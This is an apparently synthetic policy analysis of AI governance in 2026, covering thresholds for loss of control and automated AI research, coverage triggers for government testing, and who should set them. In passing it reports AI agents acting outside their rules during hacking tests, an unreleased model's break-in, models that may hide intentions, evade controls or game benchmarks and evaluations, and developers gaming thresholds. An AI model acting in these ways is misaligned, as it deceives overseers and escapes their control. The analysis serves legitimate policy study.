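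### Should proven dangers come first?

One argument for keeping loss of control off the priority list is that the risk is hard to measure, which even some of the people most worried about it acknowledge. Ajeya Cotra of METR wrote in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that researchers have no agreed way to measure whether more capable AI systems would try to weaken human control or take over completely. Companies report scores on alignment benchmarks, but outsiders can't easily tell whether training made a model safer or just taught it to do well on those benchmarks. If a government adopted a loss-of-control threshold now, it would have to enforce a number that few specialists trust.

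The threat models are also contested. Anyone proposing a path to catastrophe has to explain how an agent would go from breaking into a website to keeping power against determined opposition. None of the 2026 incidents showed that. The agents were trying to complete tests, and people contained them with ordinary measures such as reviewing code and shutting down machines. An office as small as CAISI could reasonably hire its next specialist to work on biological weapons, where the possible harm is easier to describe.

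One reason to give them priority is that the harm could be irreversible. IFP is especially worried about a model with harmful tendencies that takes full charge of developing its successors. If the successors inherited those tendencies, an office that waited for proof of the danger might not get it until people could no longer correct the model. This scenario is speculative, but so are the novel pathogens in the biological thresholds, which nobody has made.

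Independent checks are also scarce. METR can examine a company only when the company invites it. UK AISI's access isn't secure either. In September, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) reported that the institute would not get to test the two companies' new models, though it has since tested OpenAI's Astra models.

Developers also face pressure that makes their own judgement less reliable. Anthropic once promised to pause training if a model became too capable for the company to control. In February 2026 it withdrew the promise, arguing that a pause by one careful developer could leave the world less safe if others continued. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) mentioned this when OpenAI delayed its own model in August. The argument may well be right, but it gives a company a reason to continue even when it sees a danger.

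A shortage of staff is less of an obstacle to testing for loss of control than it first appears. UK AISI found the behaviour during a hacking test that it would have run anyway. An office that already gives agents long tasks can record every action outside the rules and compare the rate with that of earlier models. This would need some software and a few people to read transcripts. It wouldn't detect a model that hides its intentions, and the results alone wouldn't justify blocking a release, but it would make loss of control a regular part of testing without taking staff time from the biology team.

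### How to tell that research has doubled its pace

Automated research needs a different kind of evidence because it requires measuring a company's rate of progress. Zinner explains in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026) that Anthropic can meet its threshold either by having a model that could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or by observing or expecting two years' worth of normal progress in a single year. In the second case, automation must also plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling, and the trend must seem likely to lead to even faster progress.

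Doubling the pace of AI progress is much harder than doubling researchers' output, because progress comes from more computing power for training as well as better methods (Cotra 2026, *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*). If each normally accounts for half of progress and only methods speed up, methods have to improve three times as fast to double the overall pace, because the average of 3 and 1 is 2.

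Better methods need both labour and computing power for experiments. Cotra assumes that the two matter equally, so researchers would have to work nine times as fast to triple the rate at which methods improve. Her range for this speed-up is four to nine times, or perhaps ten after allowing for good ideas becoming harder to find. Anthropic's staff informally put their own speed-up at about 12 times, which is surprisingly close to Cotra's estimate.

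But staff estimates are weak evidence. By early 2026 models had become too capable for most of Anthropic's tests of autonomous work, so its conclusion about automated research rested mainly on a survey of 16 employees, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*. In its review of the same risk report, METR (2026) criticised the survey's size, framing and coarse questions, and thought Anthropic had overlooked the possibility of substantial acceleration well before full automation.

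METR later got far more access. From August to October its researchers examined internal data and interviewed about 15 employees, and Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, summarises the results. Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its previous pace, and METR tentatively attributed 80% of the current acceleration to AI. Several other measures give different answers:

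| Measure | Speed-up | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's models, including unreleased ones | About 2 times (1.1 to 2.9, depending on the analysis) | Mostly tasks with clear answers |
| The same trend with other companies' models added | 1.4 times | Combines companies that may automate to different degrees |
| Epoch AI's independent benchmarks, August 2026 | None visible | Cannot include models that companies keep private |
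| Google DeepMind's internal index, October 2026 | None significant | The company's own measure |

Unreleased models probably explain some of the disagreement. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that someone looking only at public models could see a single jump with Mythos and otherwise no change in pace. He adds that METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration, so the result did not just confirm what the evaluators already believed.

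Google DeepMind's finding may also reflect a real difference between companies. The news site Decrypt reported in October, in *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*, that AI wrote most of the company's production code but that humans still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. A company can therefore automate much of its programming without speeding up its overall progress. But the finding may not last. In an interview reported by The News International in late November, Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in the company's recent gains.

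#### A threshold met by expectation

Anthropic had come close to its threshold by the summer. Its public risk report in August said that AI had not yet doubled the speed of its research, but the private version put the central estimate just below a factor of 2 and called a higher figure plausible, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the private report's indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold.

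On 2 November, Anthropic told investors in papers for its stock-market listing that it might "imminently" meet the threshold. On 10 November it filed an amendment, which Zinner quotes, saying that it had now met the threshold on the basis of "what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress. Anthropic said in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated 9 November, that it did not think this model had met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain".

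The two statements are compatible, because the card covers one model and the filing covers where the company's research is heading. Counting expectations makes sense, since a benchmark shows faster progress only after the research behind it has finished. But outsiders can't check a forecast they haven't seen, and the filing does not identify the future models or specify how much acceleration Anthropic expects. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) can't make up for this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic's reason was that the information could help other developers move faster.

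A prospectus is also an odd place to announce a safety decision. *Anthropic：可能很快达到AI显著加速研发的门槛* (杨, 2026), a Chinese news report on the earlier amendment, observes that such disclosures advertise the company's technical lead as well as warning investors about new safety constraints. A company could announce acceleration early for commercial reasons, or mention every risk for legal ones. METR's findings make it unlikely that Anthropic invented the speed-up, but they don't show that November was the right time to declare the threshold met.

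Crossing the threshold does not require Anthropic to pause. Its policy calls for recording critical development work, testing models for bad behaviour, and publishing risk reports that outsiders review. The policy also describes stricter steps for the whole industry, but Anthropic does not commit to taking those alone. The company is still evaluating what the determination means.

### What governments test, and what IFP proposes

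Governments have studied how AI agents behave more than how fast AI research is moving. The AI Security Institute has tested whether models would sabotage AI safety research, cheat in evaluations, or copy themselves to other computers. In 2024 it paid for interviews with researchers about automation, but none of the work it had listed by late October 2026 measures how much AI speeds up research inside a company. In the United States, neither CAISI's published examples of priority risks nor the threshold in Executive Order 14409 covers loss of control or automated research, although classified work may.

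IFP's report responds to a July 2026 letter in which more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to help develop ways to "pace" automated AI development. IFP finds good evidence that companies are automating more of their research. It is less sure that this will speed up progress dramatically, because a shortage of data might limit the gains, or skills learned on problems with clear answers might not transfer to messier work. Its case for serious risk relies mainly on qualitative arguments.

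IFP therefore proposes preparation rather than a slowdown now. It wants CAISI to write guidelines, with advice from companies and outside evaluators, that would set out:

- how much risk is unacceptable when an AI system does AI research;
- which safeguard or release decision follows when a system reaches a given level;
- how much human oversight automated research requires.

If a company crossed a threshold, the government would encourage it to move staff and computing power from the riskiest research to safety work, or to spreading the benefits of existing models. IFP thinks progress under such a plan could still be much faster than today. CAISI would set the thresholds, which is the hardest part. IFP wants CAISI to have at least the $84 million a year that IFP proposed earlier, a direct line to a senior official, and permission to place staff inside the companies.

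It also asks companies to publish figures that would make acceleration easier to see, such as how often people review AI's work, how much computing power goes to experiments that AI designed, and how far private models are ahead of public ones. IFP would keep these disclosures voluntary. Like several bills in Congress, it would require companies to report on risk management and incidents. It points out that neither California's law nor New York's would have required OpenAI to disclose the July break-in.

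IFP considers companies' worries about commercial secrets manageable. Anthropic's redactions suggest that this is too optimistic, at least for the most important figures. IFP allows for giving particularly sensitive information only to the government, which seems more promising for forecasts and internal trends. CAISI could compare the same few figures across companies every quarter, which no single developer can do. It would need lawful access to the data and enough specialists to notice when a company had chosen a baseline that made its figures look better.

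## Which models does a threshold bring into government testing?

Testers can learn whether a model has crossed a capability threshold only by testing it, and they can't test every model. Under Executive Order 14409, for example, the NSA has to obtain a model and run its classified cyber benchmark to find out whether the order covers that model. Testers therefore first need a simpler rule, the coverage trigger, to choose which models are worth testing.

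Five kinds of trigger are in use or under discussion:

| Trigger | Examples | When the answer is known |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | 10^26 operations in President Biden's Executive Order 14110 (October 2023, revoked January 2025); 10^25 in the EU AI Act (2024); 10^26 in California's SB 53 (2025) | Usually before training starts |
| Pretraining loss | OpenAI's chief scientist proposed limits based on it in November 2026 | After the first stage of training |
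| General ability score | A score on the Epoch Capabilities Index | After training |
| Developer's own notice | A developer asks the US government whether its model counts as covered | When the developer chooses |
| Planned release | CAISI's testing agreements; SB 53's reports on new models | Shortly before release |

The compute rules in the table mostly don't require government testing. Under SB 53, developers assess their own models and publish the results. The EU Act also requires developers to do the testing, although the EU's AI Office can run its own evaluations. In the United States, whether officials examine a company's models still depends more on the company's voluntary agreement with CAISI than on any law.

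### Counting operations

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. A common rule of thumb estimates it as six times the number of active parameters (the adjustable numbers the model uses for each token) times the number of tokens of training text. By this estimate, a model with 400 billion active parameters trained on 30 trillion tokens would take about 7 × 10^25 operations, which is above the European threshold but below the Californian one.

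California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.14* directs officials who review SB 53's definitions to consider whether developers can know in advance that the law will cover them, how simple the rule is, and whether outsiders can verify which developers are covered. A compute threshold does well on the first two criteria. Developers budget for their computers months ahead and know roughly how many operations they are buying.

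Outsiders have much more trouble estimating how much compute a model used. In a discussion on *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), the LessWrong user Vladimir_Nesov recalled guessing that Anthropic had initially trained its Opus 4 models with about 3 × 10^26 operations. Nesov now thinks several of them used less than 10^26, which would put them below California's threshold.

Nesov changed the estimate because of a disclosure by Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) wrote that most of the Claude models released that year, including some at the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, often considerably fewer. According to backslashN, the count includes reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which a model practises tasks and gets rewards for doing them well.

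Anthropic did not say which models these were. Nesov's guess is that Opus 4.5 to 4.8 are below the line and that the larger Mythos and Fable models may be above it. For a frontier Claude model trained with 8 × 10^25 operations (an invented figure), the rules would work out as follows:

- The EU Act would cover it.
- Biden's order would not have covered it.
- SB 53 would not require a release report for it, even if Anthropic's larger models made the company itself subject to the law.
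- A trigger based on ability or planned release would catch it.

Kaplan thinks a developer might be able to stay at the frontier without ever using more than 10^26 operations in a single training run, because training methods keep improving. SB 53 would then cover none of that developer's models, however capable they were. Nesov estimates that if Fable 5 took 3 × 10^26 operations, methods that became available later in 2026 could produce an equally capable model with about 10^26. Two more improvements of that size would reduce that to roughly 10^25, the European threshold.

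A fixed threshold also covers more and more models that are nowhere near the frontier. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast that between 103 and 306 models will exceed 10^25 operations by the end of 2028. Epoch AI concludes that regulators must either handle a large number of models or raise the threshold over time. Raising it would reduce the number of models covered but exempt even more of the efficient models.

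The compute count has also become a less meaningful measure. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies* estimates that pretraining, the first stage, in which a model learns from large amounts of text, made up 90–99% of training compute when the EU drafted its AI Act. Developers now also use large models to write training data for smaller ones, and the rules often don't count the compute this takes. A small model can therefore gain a good deal of ability from a large one and still have a low compute count.

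#### Adding a revenue test

SB 53 reserves its heaviest duties for "large frontier developers". The California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* defines these as developers that have crossed the compute threshold and, together with their affiliates, had revenues above $500 million in the previous year. According to an analysis by the California State Assembly, they must publish a safety framework and a report on each model they release. A developer that meets only the compute threshold publishes a high-level report.

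The Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow* praises the two tests together for their clear and narrow scope, but says the definition of a frontier model could be better. In October 2026, the technology investor David Sacks objected to a federal bill, which he said Anthropic had written, that would set a lower compute threshold of 10^25. He warned that it would eventually cover most of Silicon Valley, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). A revenue test would partly address that concern, because most start-ups would face only the lighter duties.

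A company's revenue indicates what it can afford, but has little to do with how dangerous its model is. A laboratory with billions of dollars from investors and nothing yet to sell would escape the heavier duties triggered by a revenue threshold. That may be acceptable for paperwork, but a testing office should probably ignore revenue when it chooses models.

### Same loss, different ability

Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text after the first stage of training, so lower is better. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that companies agree on limits based partly on loss, and not cross each one until they can understand and monitor their models well enough. He intended the limits to slow development, but a government could also use loss to decide which models to test. It would have the number before reinforcement learning begins, and loss doesn't saturate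 as easily as an exam score.

Kaplan's main objection is that loss doesn't reflect anything a model learns after the loss is measured. The figures below come from Kaplan's charts, as reported in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), an article by the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心. The ability scores use Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. The two thresholds in the last columns are invented.

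| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Ability score | Caught by a loss line at 0.890? | Caught by a score line at 140? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 | No | No |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 | No | Yes |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 | No | Yes |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 | Yes | No |

The loss threshold includes GPT-4.5 but excludes o1 and o3, which were more capable. OpenAI had given those two models much more reinforcement learning, which made them far better at reasoning but barely affects loss. Similarly, Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet all had a loss of about 0.279, while their scores rose from 130 to 132.9 and then 140.5. A testing office that used only loss to choose models and skipped Claude 3.5 Sonnet would have had no reason to test Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

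Comparing companies is also difficult because each one measures loss on its own text. Anthropic's losses are around 0.25 and OpenAI's around 0.8, but that difference doesn't show that Anthropic's models are better. To compare them, a government would need a common set of text kept out of every company's training data, and access to models at a stage when companies rarely show them to anyone.

Loss is still useful as an early warning. Anthropic's strongest internal model in November 2026 had both the lowest loss the company has disclosed (0.225) and the highest ability score (186.3). A sharp fall in loss is a good reason to book testers for the finished model, though the lack of one doesn't justify skipping the tests.

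### An ability score as the trigger

A general ability score measures something closer to what a testing office cares about. Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* is the best-known public example, and its results up to December 2025 show which models a given threshold would have brought into testing.

A threshold of 150 would have included six models, all from OpenAI or Google DeepMind. Claude Opus 4.5 would have missed it by 0.07 points, but Epoch AI put the uncertainty in its score at roughly three points either way. Given that uncertainty, an office concerned with models at 150 should start looking at those that score about 147. A threshold of 145 would have included 15 models, three of them from China, including two that anyone could download.

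The threshold would also need regular review. The best score rose from 132 in May 2024 to 154 in November 2025, or about 15 points a year, so a threshold set at the frontier soon covers ordinary models. An office could instead test every model within ten points of the current best. That would keep the number of models manageable, but a model doesn't become less dangerous when someone builds a better one. A moving threshold only makes sense if the office has already tested models at the older level and knows what they can do.

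A general score can also miss a model that is excellent at hacking but mediocre at everything else, because its average may be unremarkable. General tests are becoming less informative about some of the risks in question, too. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues at METR (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that models' abilities at AI research are getting harder to measure.

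### Models that slip past

Five groups of models are easy to miss, and no trigger catches all of them:

| Group | What would catch it | What would miss it |
|---|---|---|
| Models used only inside a company | Compute or loss reported during training; the developer's notice | Planned release |
| Open-weight models | Planned release, if testers get access before publication | A public score, which comes too late |
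| Foreign models without early access | A public ability score, after release | The developer's notice; testing agreements |
| Small specialised models | A separate compute line or test for that field | General compute, loss and ability lines |
| Later upgrades | A repeated ability score; a rule on modified models | Loss; usually compute |

In September 2026 Anthropic had an internal model that scored 181.8 on its ability index, while Claude Fable 5.2, the strongest model it had released by early December, scored 179.4. An office that tested only models planned for release would have been at least one model behind for months. Rosen and Covino write in *After Mythos* that existing US testing agreements appear to cover only models that companies intend to release, and they want CAISI to negotiate access to the others. Access to internal models matters most for testing loss of control and automated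 research, because a company's own agents can cause harm even if no outside customer uses them. The July break-in at Hugging Face involved an unreleased OpenAI model.

SB 53 requires large developers to send the state regular summaries of their assessments of risks from internal use, but these summaries can't replace testing. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic promises to embed outside evaluators with access comparable to that of its own risk teams. Kaplan also refers to a proposal by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that a company should wait some days after training a new model before using it for AI research. This would make the end of training a trigger for testing, which none of the laws does, and give testers time to work before that use begins.

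Developers can't recall open-weight models after publication, so testing has to happen before release. Toh and Jain (2026) point out in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* that users can retrain a downloaded model, connect it to tools and pass it on, and that testers learn little about these copies by evaluating the original. In one experiment they cite, researchers undid the safety training of a 70-billion-parameter model for less than $200. Testers should therefore disregard an open model's safeguards and try some cheap retraining to see what a modified copy could do.

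Rosen and Covino estimate that China's AI developers are seven to eight months behind the US frontier. On Epoch AI's index, the best Chinese model was almost nine points behind the leader in December 2025, so a threshold covering only models within eight points of the leader would have included no Chinese models. The delay helps CAISI, which has often had months to test American models at a given level before a Chinese model reaches it. CAISI can then run the same tests as soon as the Chinese model is public, as the British and American offices did with Kimi K3 within a week of its launch. But testing after release gives defenders much less warning than they get when a company hands over its model early.

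Biden's order set a separate threshold for models trained mainly on biological sequence data, at 10^23 operations, a thousandth of the general threshold. This is a sensible way to catch the small, specialised biological design tools that chatbot tests miss, although the government would need a new threshold for each field that worries it.

**Later upgrades.** A model can improve a lot after its first test. Caputo (2025) warned in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* that rules built around the scale of pretraining would struggle as companies turned to methods such as letting a model reason for longer before it answers, which adds nothing to training compute. SB 53 covers some upgrades by requiring a new report when a developer releases a "substantially modified" frontier model, as the National Law Review explains, but this requirement doesn't apply when a customer connects an unchanged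 model to better tools. The practical answer is to rerun a cheap test on public models every few months, using the best tools available at the time.

### Staying just below the line

A developer that knows the threshold can plan around it. It might stop a training run at 9.9 × 10^25 operations, or use a large internal model to train a smaller one that it sells. Even managers acting in good faith will ask their engineers whether they have to cross the threshold if doing so costs money and delays a launch.

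Loss is especially easy to manipulate. Kaplan explains that a company could make its loss look worse without weakening the finished model, for instance by changing how training ends. This costs almost nothing because customers don't pay for pretraining loss, as 杨 also reports. A low ability score is more expensive to produce, because the company has to sell a worse product or lie about it. This argument works better for public models than for internal ones, which have no customers. A company could test an internal model half-heartedly and report an honest but low score.

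A threshold can also push research in a worse direction. Kaplan fears that companies facing a limit on loss would build smaller base models and rely more on reinforcement learning, where badly designed rewards can teach a model to misbehave. Anthropic compared four recent models that went through the same later training, and the misbehaviour score fell from 3.19 for the smallest to 2.67 for the largest. Kaplan calls this preliminary evidence. The largest model was also the most aware that it was being tested, which may have lowered its score. A threshold that triggers testing should distort research less than a limit would, because a company that crosses it can still go ahead.

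Developers can't plan around a secret threshold in the same way. This is an advantage of the classified cyber threshold, but it fails all three of California's tests. A company can't know before training whether its model will be covered, and nobody outside the government can check that officials treat two companies alike. Developers may also be able to work out the threshold, because the order lets them ask about models still under development. If the threshold could be at any of 100 levels, seven well-chosen yes-or-no questions would be enough to find it, though this would take a while because each question requires a model at the right level.

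A reasonable compromise is for governments to publish the rule for which models get tested but keep the test questions secret. Companies could then plan their schedules without being able to train their models on the questions.

### A cheap screen, then a deep test

*Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) recommends compute as a first filter. Models above the threshold get closer scrutiny, such as evaluations and risk assessments, and the results determine what the developer has to do. The threshold therefore only has to be good enough to pick candidates. Toh and Jain similarly say that compute should set a floor and not a ceiling, so a large training run is enough to bring a model into testing, but a small one shouldn't exempt it.

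A government can save work by screening models quickly before testing them in depth. Suppose, for illustration, that developers produce 100 new models a year and ten have a dangerous ability. A deep test takes 12 person-weeks and detects the ability in 80% of the models that have it. Deep-testing all 100 would take 1,200 person-weeks and find eight of the ten. Now suppose the government first screens each model for a day, which takes 20 person-weeks in total. The screen flags nine of the ten dangerous models and wrongly flags 18 of the 90 harmless ones. Screening every model and deep-testing only the 27 flagged ones would take 344 person-weeks, over 70% less than deep-testing them all, and would find an average of 7.2 dangerous models instead of eight.

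No later test can catch a dangerous model that the screen misses. If the screen flags only five of the ten dangerous models, the office will find four, and even a perfect deep test would find only five. The office can't see this problem in its records, because they contain deep-test results only for flagged models. A compute screen in 2026 could easily be this bad, given how many frontier Claude models were under 10^26.

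Using several triggers helps if any one of them is enough to bring a model into testing. Kaplan wants companies to track loss together with the finished model's general ability, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up research. For a testing office, combining a compute threshold of 10^25 with an ability score and a rule for internal models would cover most of the gaps in the earlier table, but it would also produce more false alarms. If two independent screens each flag 20% of harmless models, together they flag 36%, which in the example means 14 more deep tests and over 170 more person-weeks.

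The office can also check its screen by deep-testing a few models that didn't trigger it. The bad screen leaves 77 models unflagged, five of them dangerous. Testing a random sample of five would take 60 person-weeks and have a 29% chance of including at least one dangerous model. This is an inefficient way to catch dangerous models, and an office of CAISI's size might manage only one or two such checks a year. But without some sample of this kind, the office can't estimate how much its screen misses until something goes wrong.

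## Who should set the thresholds, and how should they change?

A testing office can choose the right models and test them well, yet have no influence over what the government does next. CAISI seems to have tested Anthropic's technology only days before the Commerce Department, which oversees it, used export controls to cut off access to Mythos and Fable in June 2026. According to Transformer, the results had little influence. The decision resulted from a struggle among people with influence over the president, including former White House AI adviser David Sacks, Chief of Staff Susie Wiles and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Wiles and Bessent also pressed the Commerce Department to work with Anthropic on reopening access.

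The restriction may have been justified. But the government had not yet finished its cyber threshold, so Anthropic could hardly have predicted the decision, and nobody outside the government can check it.

### Five possible deciders

Whoever sets a threshold should understand the technology, have access to classified information, gain nothing from where it is set, and be accountable for mistakes. None of the obvious candidates meets all four conditions.

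| Decider | Expertise | Access to secrets | Conflict of interest | Accountability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI developers | Know their own models best | Full access to their models, little to weapons data | A strict threshold delays their products | To shareholders, and to courts after a harm |
| Civilian testing office | Strong, but with few staff | Some, through partner agencies | Its department may want to promote the industry | To ministers and legislators |
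| Intelligence agency | Strongest on hacking | The most | May want to use the abilities it judges | Mostly behind closed doors |
| Independent body | Varies | Only with clearances and contracts | Depends on who pays | To whoever appoints or hires it |
| Legislature | Little of its own | Through a few committees | Lobbying and local industry | To voters |

Developers have set most of the thresholds so far, without always explaining them. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025) found that Anthropic's policy did not explain how the company had defined its thresholds. Anthropic kept a list of specific weapons-related abilities that worried it, but shared it only with selected organisations. Anthropic has since replaced that policy.

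A developer's threshold also triggers only that developer's own measures, and outsiders have no reliable way to confirm that a model has crossed it (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, 2026, *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*). In a September 2026 letter, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and allies including Consumer Reports and Public Citizen asked the Senate to let the government, not the companies, set binding standards. They also called for mandatory independent audits.

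A civilian office has less to gain from a lenient answer, but much depends on which department it belongs to. The Commerce Department exists to promote economic growth, which can conflict with issuing a warning about one of the country's most valuable companies. Transformer reports that some lawmakers have considered moving CAISI from Commerce to the Energy, War or State Department for this reason. In November, PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported that CAISI officials had been asked to report informally to a White House office, which raised further doubts about their independence.

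UK AISI has no regulatory powers either, but according to Transformer it has more influence. It works with Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, and its chief technology officer also advises the prime minister on AI. This influence depends partly on personal relationships, so a change of government could end it.

The NSA has classified information and hacking expertise that a civilian office lacks. It also gathers intelligence, sometimes by exploiting software flaws, so it might hesitate to tell companies about every flaw an AI model finds. No public evidence shows that the agency has withheld such flaws, but outsiders would be unlikely to know if it had.

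The Federation of American Scientists objects that the NSA's director both sets the standard for covered frontier models and decides which models meet it, with no outside expert to catch a mistake. SecureWorld's *Trump AI Executive Order Gives NSA Classified Role Over Frontier Models* describes the order similarly. The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, says the NSA, the Treasury and CISA jointly set up the classified tests. These accounts are compatible, because three agencies can build a test and one official can judge the results. But CISA is a weak check on the NSA because, according to the Brennan Center, the administration has cut CISA's staff by a third and forced out nearly all its senior career officials.

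Congress has the best claim to decide how much risk the public should accept, because voters can remove its members. But it is badly placed to choose a test score as the threshold, because it acts slowly. By September 2026, none of the 11 AI bills that had cleared committee over the summer had reached the House floor (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). If the length of hacking task that models can complete keeps doubling every 4.7 months, then 18 months after a threshold was written, models could complete tasks about 14 times as long.

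It therefore makes sense to divide the decision. Congress could name the risks and say how much harm is too much. A civilian office could translate those limits into test scores and update the scores using classified evidence from the intelligence agencies, and an outside body could check the work. This would be slower than leaving everything to one official, so the government would also need a short-term power to stop a release while this process finishes.

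### What needs to stay secret

In August, Constantin (2026) reported in *The White House says its AI framework is done* that the benchmarks and thresholds were classified. The framework explaining the process was unclassified, but the White House would not release it. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had reviewed a draft. The nonprofit Protect Democracy Project sued under the Freedom of Information Act and reached an agreement with the government in September, but the administration then declined to produce key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

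Hsiao (2026) also reported in June, in *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push*, that the administration had halted CAISI's public assessments. The halt makes the testing even harder to follow.

The US government has good reasons to keep some details of its testing secret. A detailed list of tests would show a hostile government which abilities American officials consider most useful in an attack, and which ones they are not watching. Developers would also want low scores on these tests, and one that knew the questions could train its model to fail them while leaving the underlying skill intact. The testers would then clear a dangerous model.

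Some findings are dangerous to publish in full. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) report in *The strongest AI bills yet* that the NSA urged "immediate" action to upgrade encryption standards after OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed new results on cryptography. A government can give this kind of warning without publishing instructions for breaking the encryption.

The main problem with secrecy is that errors go uncorrected. METR could publicly question Anthropic's verdict on its research-automation threshold, but nobody outside the government can do the same for the NSA's determinations. Outsiders also can't tell whether a risk is missing from the tests because officials judged it unimportant or because they forgot it. Tech Policy Press' *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order* adds that the secrecy undermines public trust, including abroad, where allies may have to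 decide whether to rely on American results.

Governments have reason to keep test questions, attack methods and perhaps the exact threshold secret, but little reason to hide the procedure, the name of the person who decides, or what happens to a model that crosses the threshold. The August framework consists mostly of material that needs little secrecy, as the government conceded by leaving the text unclassified. Test results fall in between, so an office could publish them after a delay, much as security researchers give a company time to fix a flaw before describing it.

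### Who checks the testers?

The Federation of American Scientists wants the Defense Department to appoint outside assessors from among its federally funded research centres. These nonprofits, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, do long-term technical work for the government and already have secure facilities and cleared staff. Their contracts restrict outside work, so they don't depend on money from the developers whose models they would assess. Federal agencies would still make the final decision. The federation also wants NIST to publish criteria for the "trusted partners" who get early access to covered models, since the order contains none.

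The plan would deal with developers' conflicts of interest better than the government's. The NSA is part of the Defense Department, which would appoint the assessors and already pays them. The Federation of American Scientists counts the assessors' working relationships with the benchmarking agencies as an advantage, but an organisation may hesitate to tell a major customer that its test is poor. *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration's AI Agenda*, another of the federation's proposals, would create a research centre of the same type under the Commerce Department, which could check the NSA's work with less to lose. In either case, the extra review would have to fit into an access period of only 30 days.

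The White House has chosen to have outside auditors and independent boards check the companies' own controls. On 3 December the six companies in September's voluntary accord (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month, according to *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* (Faisal, 2026). By the end of January they are supposed to write control standards and appoint independent boards to review their compliance.

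The accord has not settled which risks the auditors should look for. A Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *白宫超级智能工作组与六家企业会面，要求年底前落实AI模型安全监督机制* (2026), says the "key areas" the new controls must monitor are not yet fully defined. An auditor hired before these areas are defined will probably check whatever the company already measures.

Anthropic's draft federal bill, shown to lawmakers in October, would also let companies pay their evaluators, as long as the fee does not depend on the result (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports*, 2026). That condition helps, but an evaluator who reports bad news may still lose next year's contract. Credit-rating agencies faced the same pressure before the 2008 financial crisis, when banks paid them to rate mortgage securities and could take their business elsewhere. Funding evaluations through a levy on all developers,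 with a public body choosing the evaluator, would avoid this.

### Who would draw the line under each proposal?

| Proposal | Risks it names | Who sets the line | What crossing it does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federation of American Scientists' assessor plan | Hacking, as in Executive Order 14409 | Federal agencies, with outside assessors | Brings the model into the order's early-access process |
| Anthropic's draft bill | Biological weapons, cyberattacks, and models that evade their developer's controls | Congress: more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in damage | Lets the government block release or use |
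| FRONTIER Act | Dangerous advanced models | A new regulator in the Commerce Department, without binding safety standards | Lets the government block the model |
| MONITOR Act | Dangerous advanced models | The regulator, through licensing | The developer can't release the model without approval |
| SAFE AI Act | Dangerous frontier models, and automated AI research | The government, through binding standards | Lets the Commerce Secretary block release |

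Anthropic's draft is the most specific about risks, but it would let the government act only if the danger was both foreseeable and imminent. That test is hard to meet for a model that might help someone build a weapon over many months. Hashim (2026) argues in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* that the draft could make blocking a dangerous model legally harder than it is now. The government's use of export controls in June supports this, since it did not require finding that the danger was foreseeable and imminent. Still, a company that has just lost access to its market through an unexplained decision can reasonably ask Congress to define the grounds for such decisions.

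The three congressional bills would give the regulator more discretion. FRONTIER and MONITOR would rely on independent organisations to test models, while SAFE AI would place government evaluators inside the companies to test models before both internal and external use. SAFE AI would also let CAISI limit how fast a developer's capabilities grow and require a given level of human oversight, which Hashim and colleagues think would allow CAISI to ban fully automated AI research. Companies would face civil penalties for violations, according to *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026). None of the three bills would override stronger state laws.

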